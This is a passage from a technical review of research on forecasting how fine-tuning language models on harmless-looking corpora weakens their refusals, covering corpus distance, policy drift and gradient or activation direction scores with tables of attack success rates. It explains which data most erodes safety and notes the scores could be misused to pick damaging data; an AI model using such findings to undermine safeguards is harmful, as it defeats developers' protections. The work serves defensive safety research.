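| Distance measured between | More damage when | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus and earlier alignment data | Near | Hsiung and colleagues |
| The corpus and safety data mixed into it | Far | Eiras and colleagues |
| Examples within the training set | Near | Hsiung and colleagues |
| The corpus and the test prompts, in style | Near | *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) |

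The first two rows can both be true because the safety data comes at different times. Eiras and colleagues mixed safety examples into the specialization corpus and found that the examples protected the model best when they copied the task's format. In the memory model of Kaplan and colleagues, overlap between two inputs determines how strongly training on one changes the answer to the other. Overlap would therefore let the specialization corpus overwrite refusals if alignment is already over, but would help refusals carry over to task-like prompts if the model trains on safety examples and the corpus together.

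The third row comes from a separate experiment. Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by embedding and trained Llama-2 7B Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of requests for lists, such as tips for staying healthy. This did more damage than training on 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier method had selected for their similarity to harmful data. Hsiung and colleagues attribute the damage to the examples being so alike, but the list format might be responsible instead, since the earlier method had also selected mostly lists.

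Other researchers have reported that harmless outliers, examples unlike the rest of their corpus, do severe damage. This finding and the result for clusters can both be true, because a hundred requests for lists can be very alike and still lie far from the center of Alpaca. An outlier can also be close to the alignment data. In a corpus of billing questions, a question about disposing of leftover opioids would be unusual and also resemble the prompts that a model learned to refuse.

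These explanations are plausible, but they are easy to produce after the fact. With enough reference points to choose from, a researcher can describe almost any harmful corpus as near one or far from another. To test the explanations, someone would have to state in advance which distance should predict the damage, then compute all of the distances for the same corpora and model.

### Similar corpora that do different damage

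Existing results already count against any measure that mainly captures subject matter. Wasserstein distance, maximum mean discrepancy and total variation all obey the triangle inequality. If $A$ is the alignment data and $X$ and $Y$ are two corpora, then

$$|d(A,X) - d(A,Y)| \le d(X,Y).$$

Two corpora that are close to each other must be almost equally far from the alignment data, whatever that data contains. A forecast based only on that distance should be almost the same for both, unless damage changes very steeply with distance.

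Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH, and on medical exam questions. At the higher learning rate, the attack success rate was twice as high after GSM8K as after MATH, while MATH and the medical questions did about the same damage. A measure that places the two math sets close together and medicine far away would not have predicted this.

The contrast is even greater between the two versions of PIQA that Eiras and colleagues used. Both covered the same subject, but only the version rewritten as instructions weakened refusal.

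An embedding distance might still forecast the damage if the embeddings capture format as well as subject. Hsiung and colleagues found clusters in Alpaca that each corresponded to a different question format, which suggests that model activations can capture format. A distance based on activations therefore has a better chance of working than one based on vocabulary. Nobody has yet shown that such a distance separates the two versions of PIQA, or that the harmful version lies on the side a forecaster would expect.

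### The missing test

Apparently, no one has published an experiment that trains one aligned model separately on many harmless corpora with a fixed recipe and compares the loss of refusal with each corpus's distance from the alignment data. In its review of explanations for safety loss, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites only Hsiung and colleagues on similarity between fine-tuning and alignment data.

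Chen and colleagues built their forecasting benchmark from 32 datasets, but none of the four signals in their forecasting method is a distance between corpora. Most of the datasets contain deliberately flawed examples. Only six are harmless sets of questions about a particular field, such as law or health, and they serve mainly as controls. *Unforgotten Safety* compares harmless corpora, but only three.

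The number of corpora matters because a small test can detect only a very strong relation. With six corpora, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $r$ is approximately

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3,$$

which gives about 20 corpora for a correlation of 0.6 and 47 for a correlation of 0.4. Noise in the measured loss lowers the correlation that a study can observe, so a weak predictor would need more.

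Such a test is feasible. Training on 47 corpora with three seeds each would take 141 runs, and Luo and colleagues did more than 1,300 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict how well fine-tuned models would perform. Their predictor combined 14 features of each dataset, including its vocabulary divergence from pretraining data, with 10 measurements from a 100-step trial run. Its typical error in predicting MMLU scores was about 1.5 points on 370 held-out runs. The trial run may account for much of that accuracy, and MMLU doesn't measure refusal. But a researcher with the same collection of models could test each one on a few hundred harmful prompts and check whether any of the dataset features forecast the damage without the trial run.

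## Does distance from the model's own outputs forecast it better?

Training on the same Hindi questions made one small model answer far more harmful prompts and another answer far fewer. A distance between two fixed corpora is the same for both models, so it could not have forecast both results. Comparing a corpus with the model's own outputs gives a separate number for each model. There are two ways to make this comparison, but only one is possible before training.

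The first measure is how improbable the starting model $M$ finds the answers in the corpus $D$:

$$s = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_M(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

This is the fine-tuning loss per token before the first training step. A forecaster gets it by running the model once over the corpus.

The other measure is policy drift, which compares $M$ with the trained model $M'$ on the questions in the corpus:

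$$d = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_M}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_M(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{M'}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)\right].$$

Nobody can compute drift until at least some training has taken place.

Improbability is only partly a distance. If $\mu$ is the distribution of corpus answers to a question, the expected loss on a whole answer is

$$H(\mu) + D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_M),$$

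where the entropy $H(\mu)$ measures how varied the answers are. Suppose a hospital has 20 equally common ways of wording a discharge letter, and the model already produces all 20 equally often. The loss is $\log 20$, or about 3.0 per letter, although the model has nothing to learn.

### Training a model on its own answers

Fraser and colleagues tested whether a model's safety after fine-tuning depends on who wrote the training answers. They kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but had their 1-billion-parameter Llama model answer them, then fine-tuned the model on those answers with five random seeds. Its harmfulness score was much lower than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model was safer after one pass than before fine-tuning, but slightly less safe than before by the end of training.

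Both versions of the experiment used LoRA and compressed weights, so those techniques can't explain most of the damage. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from data whose content or format is new to the model.

The experiment can't show which new feature matters, because a model's own answers give it almost nothing to learn. If the answers are random draws from the model's probabilities, the average gradient at the start of training is zero:

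$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_M}\left[\nabla\log\pi_M(y\mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla\pi_M(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The training updates from different answers cancel, apart from chance variation in the sample. Replacing the original answers therefore removed their unfamiliar facts, style, length and formatting at once, and any of these could have weakened refusal.

One way to separate them is to have the model rewrite the training text while keeping the facts. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) compares models fine-tuned on 5,000 synthetic news articles with models fine-tuned on the starting model's rewrites of those articles. Qwen2.5-7B's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 80.7% to 65.8% with the original articles and to 63.9% with the rewritten ones. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell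 from 85.3% to 68.1% and 65.0%, respectively.

Training on new facts made these models worse at following instructions, even when the wording was familiar. But the rewritten articles probably still had low probability under the model, because the original article was in its context during rewriting but not during training. The researchers did not test refusal.

A model can lose accuracy on other tasks even when it is trained on answers it wrote itself. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on five other tasks, two of them safety tests. Training on correct answers from the starting model caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote fresh answers before each pass over the data, it forgot little or nothing and learned at least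 about as much as it did from a larger model's answers.

The zero-gradient equation suggests why, since it holds only for answers drawn from the model in its current state and stops applying to a fixed set of answers once the weights change. Keeping only correct answers also means that the gradients from individual answers no longer cancel. The standard learning rate in these experiments was five times the one Fraser and colleagues used, which may help explain why the two results differ.

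The source of the answers also matters when developers train a model to be safer. Safety training can weaken a model's reasoning, and *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes part of this loss to training examples that do not come from the model's current outputs.

### Two laws of forgetting

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, proposed an early equation for how much a model forgets. The experiments used LoRA to train Llama 2 7B Chat on either OpenOrca instructions or 100 news articles published after the model's release. Forgetting, $L_f$, was the cross-entropy between the trained model's predictions on Wikipedia text and the starting model's predictions. It followed the fine-tuning loss $L_{ft}$ almost in a straight line:

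$$L_f \approx 2.05 - 1.73\,L_{ft}\ \text{(OpenOrca)}, \qquad L_f \approx 3.13 - 1.06\,L_{ft}\ \text{(news)}.$$

The fits had $R^2$ values of 0.945 and 0.974, so loss on the new data explained nearly all the variation in forgetting, regardless of how many weights the training updated. Kalajdzievski concluded that, for a given level of performance on the new data, neither stopping early nor training fewer weights could avoid forgetting.

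The equations are less useful for a new corpus. The same fall in loss caused 63% more forgetting with OpenOrca than with the news articles, and a forecaster can find the slope for another corpus only by training on it. Also, the checkpoints behind the high $R^2$ come from a handful of training runs, so they are not independent tests.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a law that would hold across training methods by comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the successful ones more probable. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting when both methods performed equally well on the new task. When they plotted forgetting against policy drift on the new task, the results from both methods followed a single curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.96.

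That figure comes from a small image classifier, not a language model. The researchers trained a three-layer network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it to say whether a digit was odd or even and measured how well it still recognized clothing. This network was cheap enough to train about 500 times with each method. It also allowed them to compare drift with other predictors:

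| Measured change in the network | $R^2$ with forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the other direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in activations | 0.55 |
| Total change in weights | 0.34 |

For language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Only TruthfulQA bears on a safety behavior, and none of the six measured refusal.

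Another experiment with the digit network supports the idea that drift matters more than the training method. The task accepts any even digit as the label for an even image, so many labelings are correct. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model because it builds on answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 25% of the time. Keeping only its correct answers, in their existing proportions, gives the always-correct distribution $q$ with the smallest $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_M)$ from the model's original distribution $\pi_M$. That divergence is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. It is much larger for a distribution that always gives a textbook answer the model would hardly ever write.

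The law is of limited use to a hospital choosing a corpus, because drift can be measured only after training, when the hospital can test the model's refusals directly. The digit experiment also used the same images throughout, varying the method, learning rate and labels, so it doesn't show that drift can rank corpora with different questions.

### Drift failed to predict forgetting consistently

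Padmanabhan and colleagues checked the law on their news articles and on 3,226 biomedical documents from BioASQ. For each model and corpus, they correlated drift on the training data with the loss of instruction following and mathematical ability.

| Corpus | Model | Correlation with loss on IFEval | Correlation with loss on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| News | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.50 |
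| BioASQ | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| BioASQ | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The correlations are moderate for news and mostly negative for BioASQ, where more drift went with less forgetting. Each is computed from only six points, so none is statistically significant, and the negative ones don't show that drift protects a model. Still, an $R^2$ of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84, and if the true correlation were that high, a sample of six points would very rarely give −0.55, so the law probably isn't equally strong for every corpus. Chen, Razin and colleagues also report that drift and forgetting were not always linked in their experiments.

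If drift causes forgetting, penalizing drift on the training data should prevent it, but the penalty did not work reliably. After training on the news articles, Llama scored 64.9% on instruction following with the penalty and 68.1% without it. On the same articles, the penalty raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 64.4% to 70.0%, most of the way back to its original 72.7%.

Padmanabhan and colleagues had more success predicting which abilities a model would lose. They compared each aligned model with its pretrained version on seven benchmarks. The abilities that had improved most, such as instruction following and mathematics, also deteriorated most when the aligned model was fine-tuned on the news articles and BioASQ. The correlation between gain and loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth.

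A developer can make this comparison before specialization if the pretrained version is public. Refusal also comes largely from alignment training, so the pattern suggests that refusal should be fragile. However, the gain from alignment, like the refusal margin, can help compare models but not corpora.

### Small drift on medicine, large drift on harmful requests

Even a law that perfectly predicted drift on domain questions might not predict refusal, because the same change to a model can have very different effects on different prompts. Suppose a model begins 99% of its replies to medical questions and 5% of its replies to harmful requests with an answer, and the rest with a refusal. Medical training then multiplies the odds of an answer by 20 on every prompt.

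| Prompt | Answers before | Answers after | KL divergence at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 99% | 99.95% | 0.02 |
| Harmful request | 5% | 51.3% | 0.52 |

The KL divergence for harmful requests is

$$0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.513} + 0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.487} \approx 0.52,$$

about 25 times the divergence for medical questions. The model was already answering nearly every medical question, so there was little room for change. The corpus also contains no refusals that would hold the model back on harmful requests.

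Averaging over tokens can hide the change again. Drift is an average over the starting model's replies, and most of its replies to harmful requests are refusals. Once a refusal has begun, both models may continue it in the same way. If a refusal is 100 tokens long and only the first token's probabilities have changed, average drift on harmful requests is about 0.005 per token. New medical facts could easily cause an average drift of 0.05 per token on medical questions, so drift would be higher on the prompts where the model still behaves safely.

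Drift on harmful prompts is the more relevant measure for refusal, and under a strong assumption it equals the safety loss. *DataShield* used HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts, to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and found minimal drift after training on the harmless examples it had ranked as low-risk. But this comparison also requires a model that has already been fine-tuned.

### What happens to refusal itself

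Lost skills can be a poor predictor of lost refusals. Kalajdzievski found that training on the news articles hurt performance on ARC, a test of science reasoning, more than training on OpenOrca did, but reduced refusals less. In a small sample of 50 harmful requests, the starting model refused 32, the model trained on the news articles refused 24, and the model trained on OpenOrca refused 16.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured safety after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, where a program can check the answers. Across six models and five sets of harmful prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points on average. It rose by 24.8 points in two models that other developers had specialized in mathematics with supervised fine-tuning.

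Four of the six models trained with reinforcement learning became less safe on the largest set of prompts, 1,000 from BeaverTails, which the average doesn't show. Their losses ranged from 0.6 to 5.8 points. The two models that became safer were both built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had answered 62.6% of the prompts harmfully before this training. The table shows the three specialized versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which allow the fairest comparison.

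| Training on mathematics | Harmful answers on BeaverTails (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 27.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 50.3 |

Reinforcement learning did the least damage, which is consistent with the drift account, but it still reduced safety on this test. The developers of the three models also chose their own training data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. The comparison is of training methods rather than measured amounts of drift.

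Cho and colleagues also prove a bound that connects drift to safety. On any prompt $x$, the probability of a safe answer changes by at most

$$\sqrt{\chi^2\bigl(\pi_{M'}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_M(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)},$$

where $\chi^2$ is another divergence measure, based on squared differences in probability. The drift in this bound is on the same prompt as the safety score, so small drift on medical questions gives no guarantee about harmful requests. For the harmful request in the example above, the bound is about 2.1, although a probability can't change by more than 1.

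None of these experiments tested, across a range of harmless corpora, whether more improbable answers lead to a greater loss of refusal. Two findings cast doubt on whether total improbability would be enough to predict that loss. Training on invented places with realistic names displaced far more facts than training on places with random identifiers, though both kinds were new to the model. Multiple-choice corpora often did not reduce refusal, even though their one-letter answers are unusual.

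Whether an improbable answer replaces a refusal may matter more than how improbable it is. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), safety degraded more when harmless training answers more strongly contradicted the starting model's tendency to refuse. A pharmacy corpus could contain such answers without any harmful purpose, such as the lethal dose of a drug in reply to a question the aligned model would have declined. An obscure fact about drug storage might be just as improbable without training the model to answer questions it used to refuse.

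## Does the direction of the training signal forecast it better?

A direction score measures how strongly a training example pushes a model toward or away from a safety behavior. It could distinguish between two answers that are equally improbable under the starting model when only one of them pushes the model away from refusing. A developer would mostly use it to screen a corpus before training, scoring every example and removing or inspecting the worst ones. Someone could also misuse the scores to pick harmless-looking data that damages a model.

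In several experiments, researchers found the damaging examples within a corpus using these scores. There is much less evidence that the scores are useful for comparing one corpus with another.

### The effect of one training step

Let $L_s$ be the model's loss on a fixed set of refusals to harmful requests, so a higher $L_s$ means that the refusals have become less probable. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of that loss and $g_z$ the gradient of the training loss on one example $z$. A training step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_z$. If the step is small, the safety loss changes by approximately

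$$L_s(\theta-\eta g_z)-L_s(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\langle g_s,g_z\rangle.$$

The step makes refusals more probable when the two gradients point in similar directions, giving a positive inner product, and less probable when they point in opposing directions, which researchers call gradient conflict.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.1 and the safety gradient is $(2,1)$.

| Example | Gradient | Inner product with $(2,1)$ | Change in safety loss |
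|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(1,1)$ | 3 | −0.3 |
| B | $(-2,1)$ | −3 | +0.3 |
| C | $(-1,2)$ | 0 | 0 |

B and C move the weights equally far, but only B weakens refusal. The Fisher estimate ignores the sign, so it would give A and B the same score.

The gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, so the batch's score is the average of its examples' scores. A batch made up of A and B would leave the safety loss unchanged. In principle, a whole corpus also has a score, which is the average over all its examples.

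This holds only near the starting weights, but a real run takes hundreds of steps. The score also requires a nonzero safety gradient. In Springer and colleagues' idealized case, the model is already optimal, so the average safety gradient and every score are zero. Using harmful answers as a reference avoids this problem because an aligned model assigns them low probability, which makes their gradients large.

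The same formula would work for honesty or calibration, given a loss that measures them. The tests below nearly all concern refusal.

### Similarity to harmful answers

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, scored the examples in Alpaca and Dolly after removing openly harmful entries. Their gradient score is

$$\langle g_z,g_{\text{harm}}\rangle-\langle g_z,g_{\text{safe}}\rangle,$$

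where $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient of a few harmful answers and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average gradient of safe answers to the same requests. A high score means that training on $z$ makes the harmful answers more probable relative to the safe ones. They also tried a simpler score, the similarity between the model's activations on an example and on harmful answers.

They then trained Llama-2 7B Chat on 100 examples at a time, with five seeds. The original model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%.

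| Training data | ASR, Alpaca (%) | ASR, Dolly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 highest by activation similarity | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 highest by gradient score | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| 100 lowest by gradient score | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| Full dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

The highest-scored Alpaca examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful examples, which gave 65.8%. The ranking was less reliable at the low end. On Dolly, the lowest-scored examples did more damage than random ones, but this could be chance, since the standard deviation across seeds was 12 points.

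The gradient ranking failed when it did not use safe answers as a second reference. Fine-tuning on the 100 Dolly examples most similar to harmful answers gave an attack success rate of 4.9%, compared with 47.9% for the 100 least similar. He et al. suspect that the one-sided score misses a confounding factor. This could be something harmful and safe answers share, since both are fluent replies to the same request.

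For example, suppose one weight controls general style and the other controls compliance, with $g_{\text{harm}}=(3,1)$ and $g_{\text{safe}}=(3,-1)$. An example with gradient $(2,-1)$ has an inner product of 5 with the harmful gradient, while one with gradient $(0,1)$ has an inner product of 1. The one-sided score therefore rates $(2,-1)$ as more dangerous, although it pushes toward refusal. Subtracting the inner products with the safe gradient, 7 and −1, gives −2 and 2, which correctly ranks $(0,1)$ as more dangerous.

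Fine-tuned models seem to share a large component in how their activations shift. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of a Qwen model, each fine-tuned for a different trait. One shared direction made up about half the length of each version's shift.

A score that makes no reference to safety can also find damaging examples. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looks for outliers using the squared length of each example's gradient, $\langle g_z,g_z\rangle$, adjusted for answer length because the unadjusted score mostly selected very short answers. After training on the 100 highest-scored examples, Llama-2 7B Chat had an average harmfulness rating, from 1 to 5, of 3.47 for Alpaca and 3.71 for Dolly. Random examples gave 1.13 and 1.21. The method of He and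 colleagues, which uses the gradient's direction, gave 3.52 and 3.40, so knowing the direction added little on this model.

### A compliance direction in the activations

*DataShield* avoids computing gradients for each example. It takes harmful requests, pairs each with a compliant answer and a refusal, and subtracts the model's average activation on the refusals from its average activation on the compliant answers. The result, scaled to length 1, is a compliance direction $v$. The score of a training example is

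$$\bigl(h(y')-h(y)\bigr)\cdot v,$$

where $h(y')$ is the average activation on the training answer and $h(y)$ is the average on the answer the model would have given itself. A high score means that the training answer is more compliant than the model's own. To save time, the researchers replaced $h(y)$ with the activation at the end of the prompt.

The method is closely related to persona vectors, activation directions for character traits that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025. Similar directions can track a model during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) extracts seven trait directions from the starting model, then measures how far each checkpoint's activations on 115 neutral prompts have moved along them. This might give an early warning, but it relies on checkpoints from a training run, so it doesn't forecast the result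 from the data.

The table shows ASR on DirectHarm4 after LoRA training on examples that DataShield ranked. The last two columns come from a separate experiment with 10,000 random examples from each corpus.

| Model and corpus | Before (%) | 1,000 lowest (%) | 1,000 random (%) | 1,000 highest (%) | 10,000 (%) | 10,000 minus top 20% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8 | 1.5 | 36.8 | 63.8 | 23.8 | 14.3 |
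| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8 | 2.0 | 37.0 | 91.0 | 79.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0 | 0.8 | 26.3 | 47.0 | 61.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0 | 3.3 | 21.5 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 45.5 | 61.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 51.3 |

The score separates the extremes very well, but removing the worst fifth of a corpus, a more realistic use, helped less. ASR fell in all six cases, though only Llama 3 on Alpaca returned close to its starting rate, so the damage isn't confined to a few bad examples that a developer can delete.

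Part of the score's success may come from features that a person could see without running a model. In Dolly, the highest-scored examples were more often brainstorming and open questions with long answers, while the lowest-scored were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage. This fits Eiras and colleagues' finding that format matters, and a developer could easily sort a corpus by task type. Some high-scored examples also had questionable content, including an answer that explains how to fake a fever with a thermometer and a lightbulb to skip school.

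### Directions taken from trained weights

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* gets its reference directions by training copies of the model. One copy learns from unsafe answers, and its change in weights gives a danger direction. Another goes through further safety training, which gives a safety direction. For each weight matrix $m$, let $\Delta W_m(z)$ be the change that one step on example $z$ would make. The score is

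$$\sum_m\left\langle\frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\|\Delta W_m(z)\|},\;\hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle,$$

where $\hat V$ denotes a direction scaled to length 1.

Most earlier tests covered only the extremes of a ranking. This study trained a separate model on each of five groups of 1,000 examples, spaced from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The table shows ASR for Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, using this ranking and four others of the same corpus.

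| Ranking method | Highest risk (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) | Fourth (%) | Lowest risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger minus safety direction | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Safety rating of the answer text | 59.8 | 14.9 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Gradient score of He and colleagues | 3.5 | 28.9 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 15.6 |
| Activation similarity of He and colleagues | 9.6 | 16.4 | 52.2 | 27.6 | 25.6 |
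| Outlier score of Guan and colleagues | 48.4 | 34.7 | 7.3 | 36.4 | 20.9 |

The new score ranked the five groups correctly in 10 of 12 settings, which covered three models, two corpora and two versions of the danger direction. A random ranking would be correct one time in 120. The gradient score of He and colleagues ranked the groups correctly in one of six settings, and Guan and colleagues' outlier score in none. A method that finds 100 very damaging examples for one model may therefore be of little use on the rest of the corpus or on another model.

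The safety rating in the second row predicts risk almost as well as the new score. An existing model reads each training answer and rates how safe it is, without using gradients. Across all settings, the average gap in ASR between the highest- and lowest-risk groups was 43.8 points for this rating and 49.9 for the new score. Much of the information about risk therefore seems to be visible in the text of the answers.

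The new score also used information that a forecaster might not have. The researchers computed it at points where safety was especially sensitive to change, rather than at the original weights, and they found the points for the danger direction through pilot training on Alpaca or Dolly. In three of the 12 settings, they switched from the most sensitive point to another because the first ranked the corpus poorly, so their choice depended on the outcome the score was supposed to predict.

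The fairest results come from four settings that ranked Alpaca using a pilot run on Dolly, with no such switch reported. The order was right in three. In the fourth, ASR fell from 30.0% in the highest-risk group to 1.5% in the next, with differences of at most two points among the rest. The method therefore seems to carry over to a new corpus, though it still needs a full pilot run on another.

Scores from Qwen3-8B also correctly ordered the five groups for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A developer could therefore screen data with a small model before training a large one.

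Predicting the order is easier than predicting the size of the loss. During training on Dolly, Qwen3-8B first moved quickly along the danger direction while its safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4. Its movement then slowed, but the rating fell to below 1. The same amount of movement can do little harm early in training and much more later, so a score computed at one point can't reflect both.

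### Filtering almost a million examples

Calculating a gradient for every example takes a lot of compute, so researchers had used gradient scores only on fairly small datasets. Reddy and colleagues compressed the gradients and computed them for only the last four layers of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. This let them process all of Tulu 3, the public dataset they filtered, in about an hour on eight GPUs.

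They trained four models, with three seeds each, on the 80% of examples that the filter kept. They then tested the models with an automated attack that adds an optimized string of characters to each harmful request.

| Model | All data (% ASR) | Random 20% removed (% ASR) | Filter of He and colleagues (% ASR) | New filter (% ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
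| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The new filter beat random removal for every model, so the ranking is informative. The paper's headline reduction in ASR of up to 22% is relative. The absolute drop was 5 to 11 percentage points, and most of the vulnerability remained.

For the 1B Llama model, ASR fell steadily to 30.3% as the share of data removed rose to 20%, but climbed back to 39.0% when 40% was removed. One likely reason is that the filter removes some of the refusals in Tulu 3. At the 20% setting, it had already discarded about 40% of the examples in two subsets of safety-related prompts, including plain refusals. A score based only on similarity to unsafe answers can easily confuse refusals with unsafe answers, because both respond to the same requests. Oddly, this one-sided filter still did better than He and colleagues' two-sided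 filter, which had needed its second reference to work on Alpaca and Dolly.

A more basic reason for caution is that some links between data and behavior may show up in the gradients only after training has changed the model. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradient similarity to harmful answers could distinguish insecure code from secure code. With gradients from models already trained on the insecure code, the AUROC was 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen. With gradients from the original models, it was 0.431 and 0.552, close to chance.

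### When low-scoring examples also break refusal

Guo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against direction scores. They used two rankings, one based on He and colleagues' method and one from Guan and colleagues, to select the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. They then used these examples to train all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and of two versions that had received extra safety training.

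| Starting model | Random (% ASR) | Least conflict, He and colleagues (% ASR) | Least conflict, Guan and colleagues (% ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With about 10,000 safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

They write that high-conflict examples did comparable damage, but give no figures. They conclude that conflict affects how severe the loss is but isn't necessary for it, and that the general drift of fine-tuning is enough to break refusal.

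The scores had some predictive value here, since the low-conflict examples did 9 to 29 points less damage than random ones in five of six comparisons. But a developer who trained only on the examples rated safest would still have ended up with a model that answered more than half of the harmful requests.

Other researchers had much better results with low-scored data, perhaps partly because of how Guo and colleagues built their ranking. As Guo and colleagues describe it, their version of He and colleagues' method compares examples only with harmful answers, so their experiment doesn't test the better version of the score, which also uses safe answers. He and colleagues had already found that the harmful-only version fails on Alpaca, where the lowest-scored examples gave an ASR of 53.1%, compared with 3.8% when safe answers were included.

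The amount of damage from random data also differs between studies. Fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 13% for He and colleagues and 76% for Guo and colleagues. They used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes, but different models, test prompts and judges. If almost any data makes a model unsafe, choosing the data carefully can't help much. DataShield and the parameter-dynamics study both used LoRA, which usually does less damage. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples, ASR was between 0.1% and 24.5%, but they didn't report results for ranked subsets with it.

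The next term in the approximation shows how harsh training could swamp the direction of the data. If $g$ is the gradient of the training data and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss, the change from one step is approximately

$$-\eta\,\langle g_s,g\rangle+\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,g^\top Hg.$$

Suppose the inner product is 1, so the data pushes toward refusal, and $g^\top Hg$ is 20. With a learning rate of 0.01, the safety loss changes by $-0.01+0.001=-0.009$, and refusal gets slightly stronger. With a learning rate of 0.2, it changes by $-0.2+0.4=+0.2$, and refusal gets weaker. Direction scores include only the first term, so they predict stronger refusal in both cases.

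This would reconcile the two sets of results, and it fits Guo and colleagues' view that fine-tuning disrupts the routing from recognizing harm to refusing. But it is untested, and an experiment would have to train one model on the same ranked subsets both gently and harshly. The closest evidence is that the parameter-dynamics score's five groups stayed in order at every learning rate the researchers tried with Qwen3-8B on Dolly.

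### From ranking examples to ranking corpora

The comparisons above mostly rank examples within Alpaca, Dolly or Tulu 3, which are general instruction datasets. None of these studies uses direction scores to forecast which of several medical, legal or financial corpora will degrade safety the most, which is the kind of comparison a hospital needs when choosing between corpora.

DataShield reports a correlation above 0.9 between a dataset's average score and GPT-4's ratings of how compliant its answers are. The comparison covered several datasets, with both compliant and refusing answers, but didn't involve training a model on any of them. The correlation therefore shows that the score measures compliance in text, but it doesn't show whether the score predicts that a model trained on that text will refuse less often.

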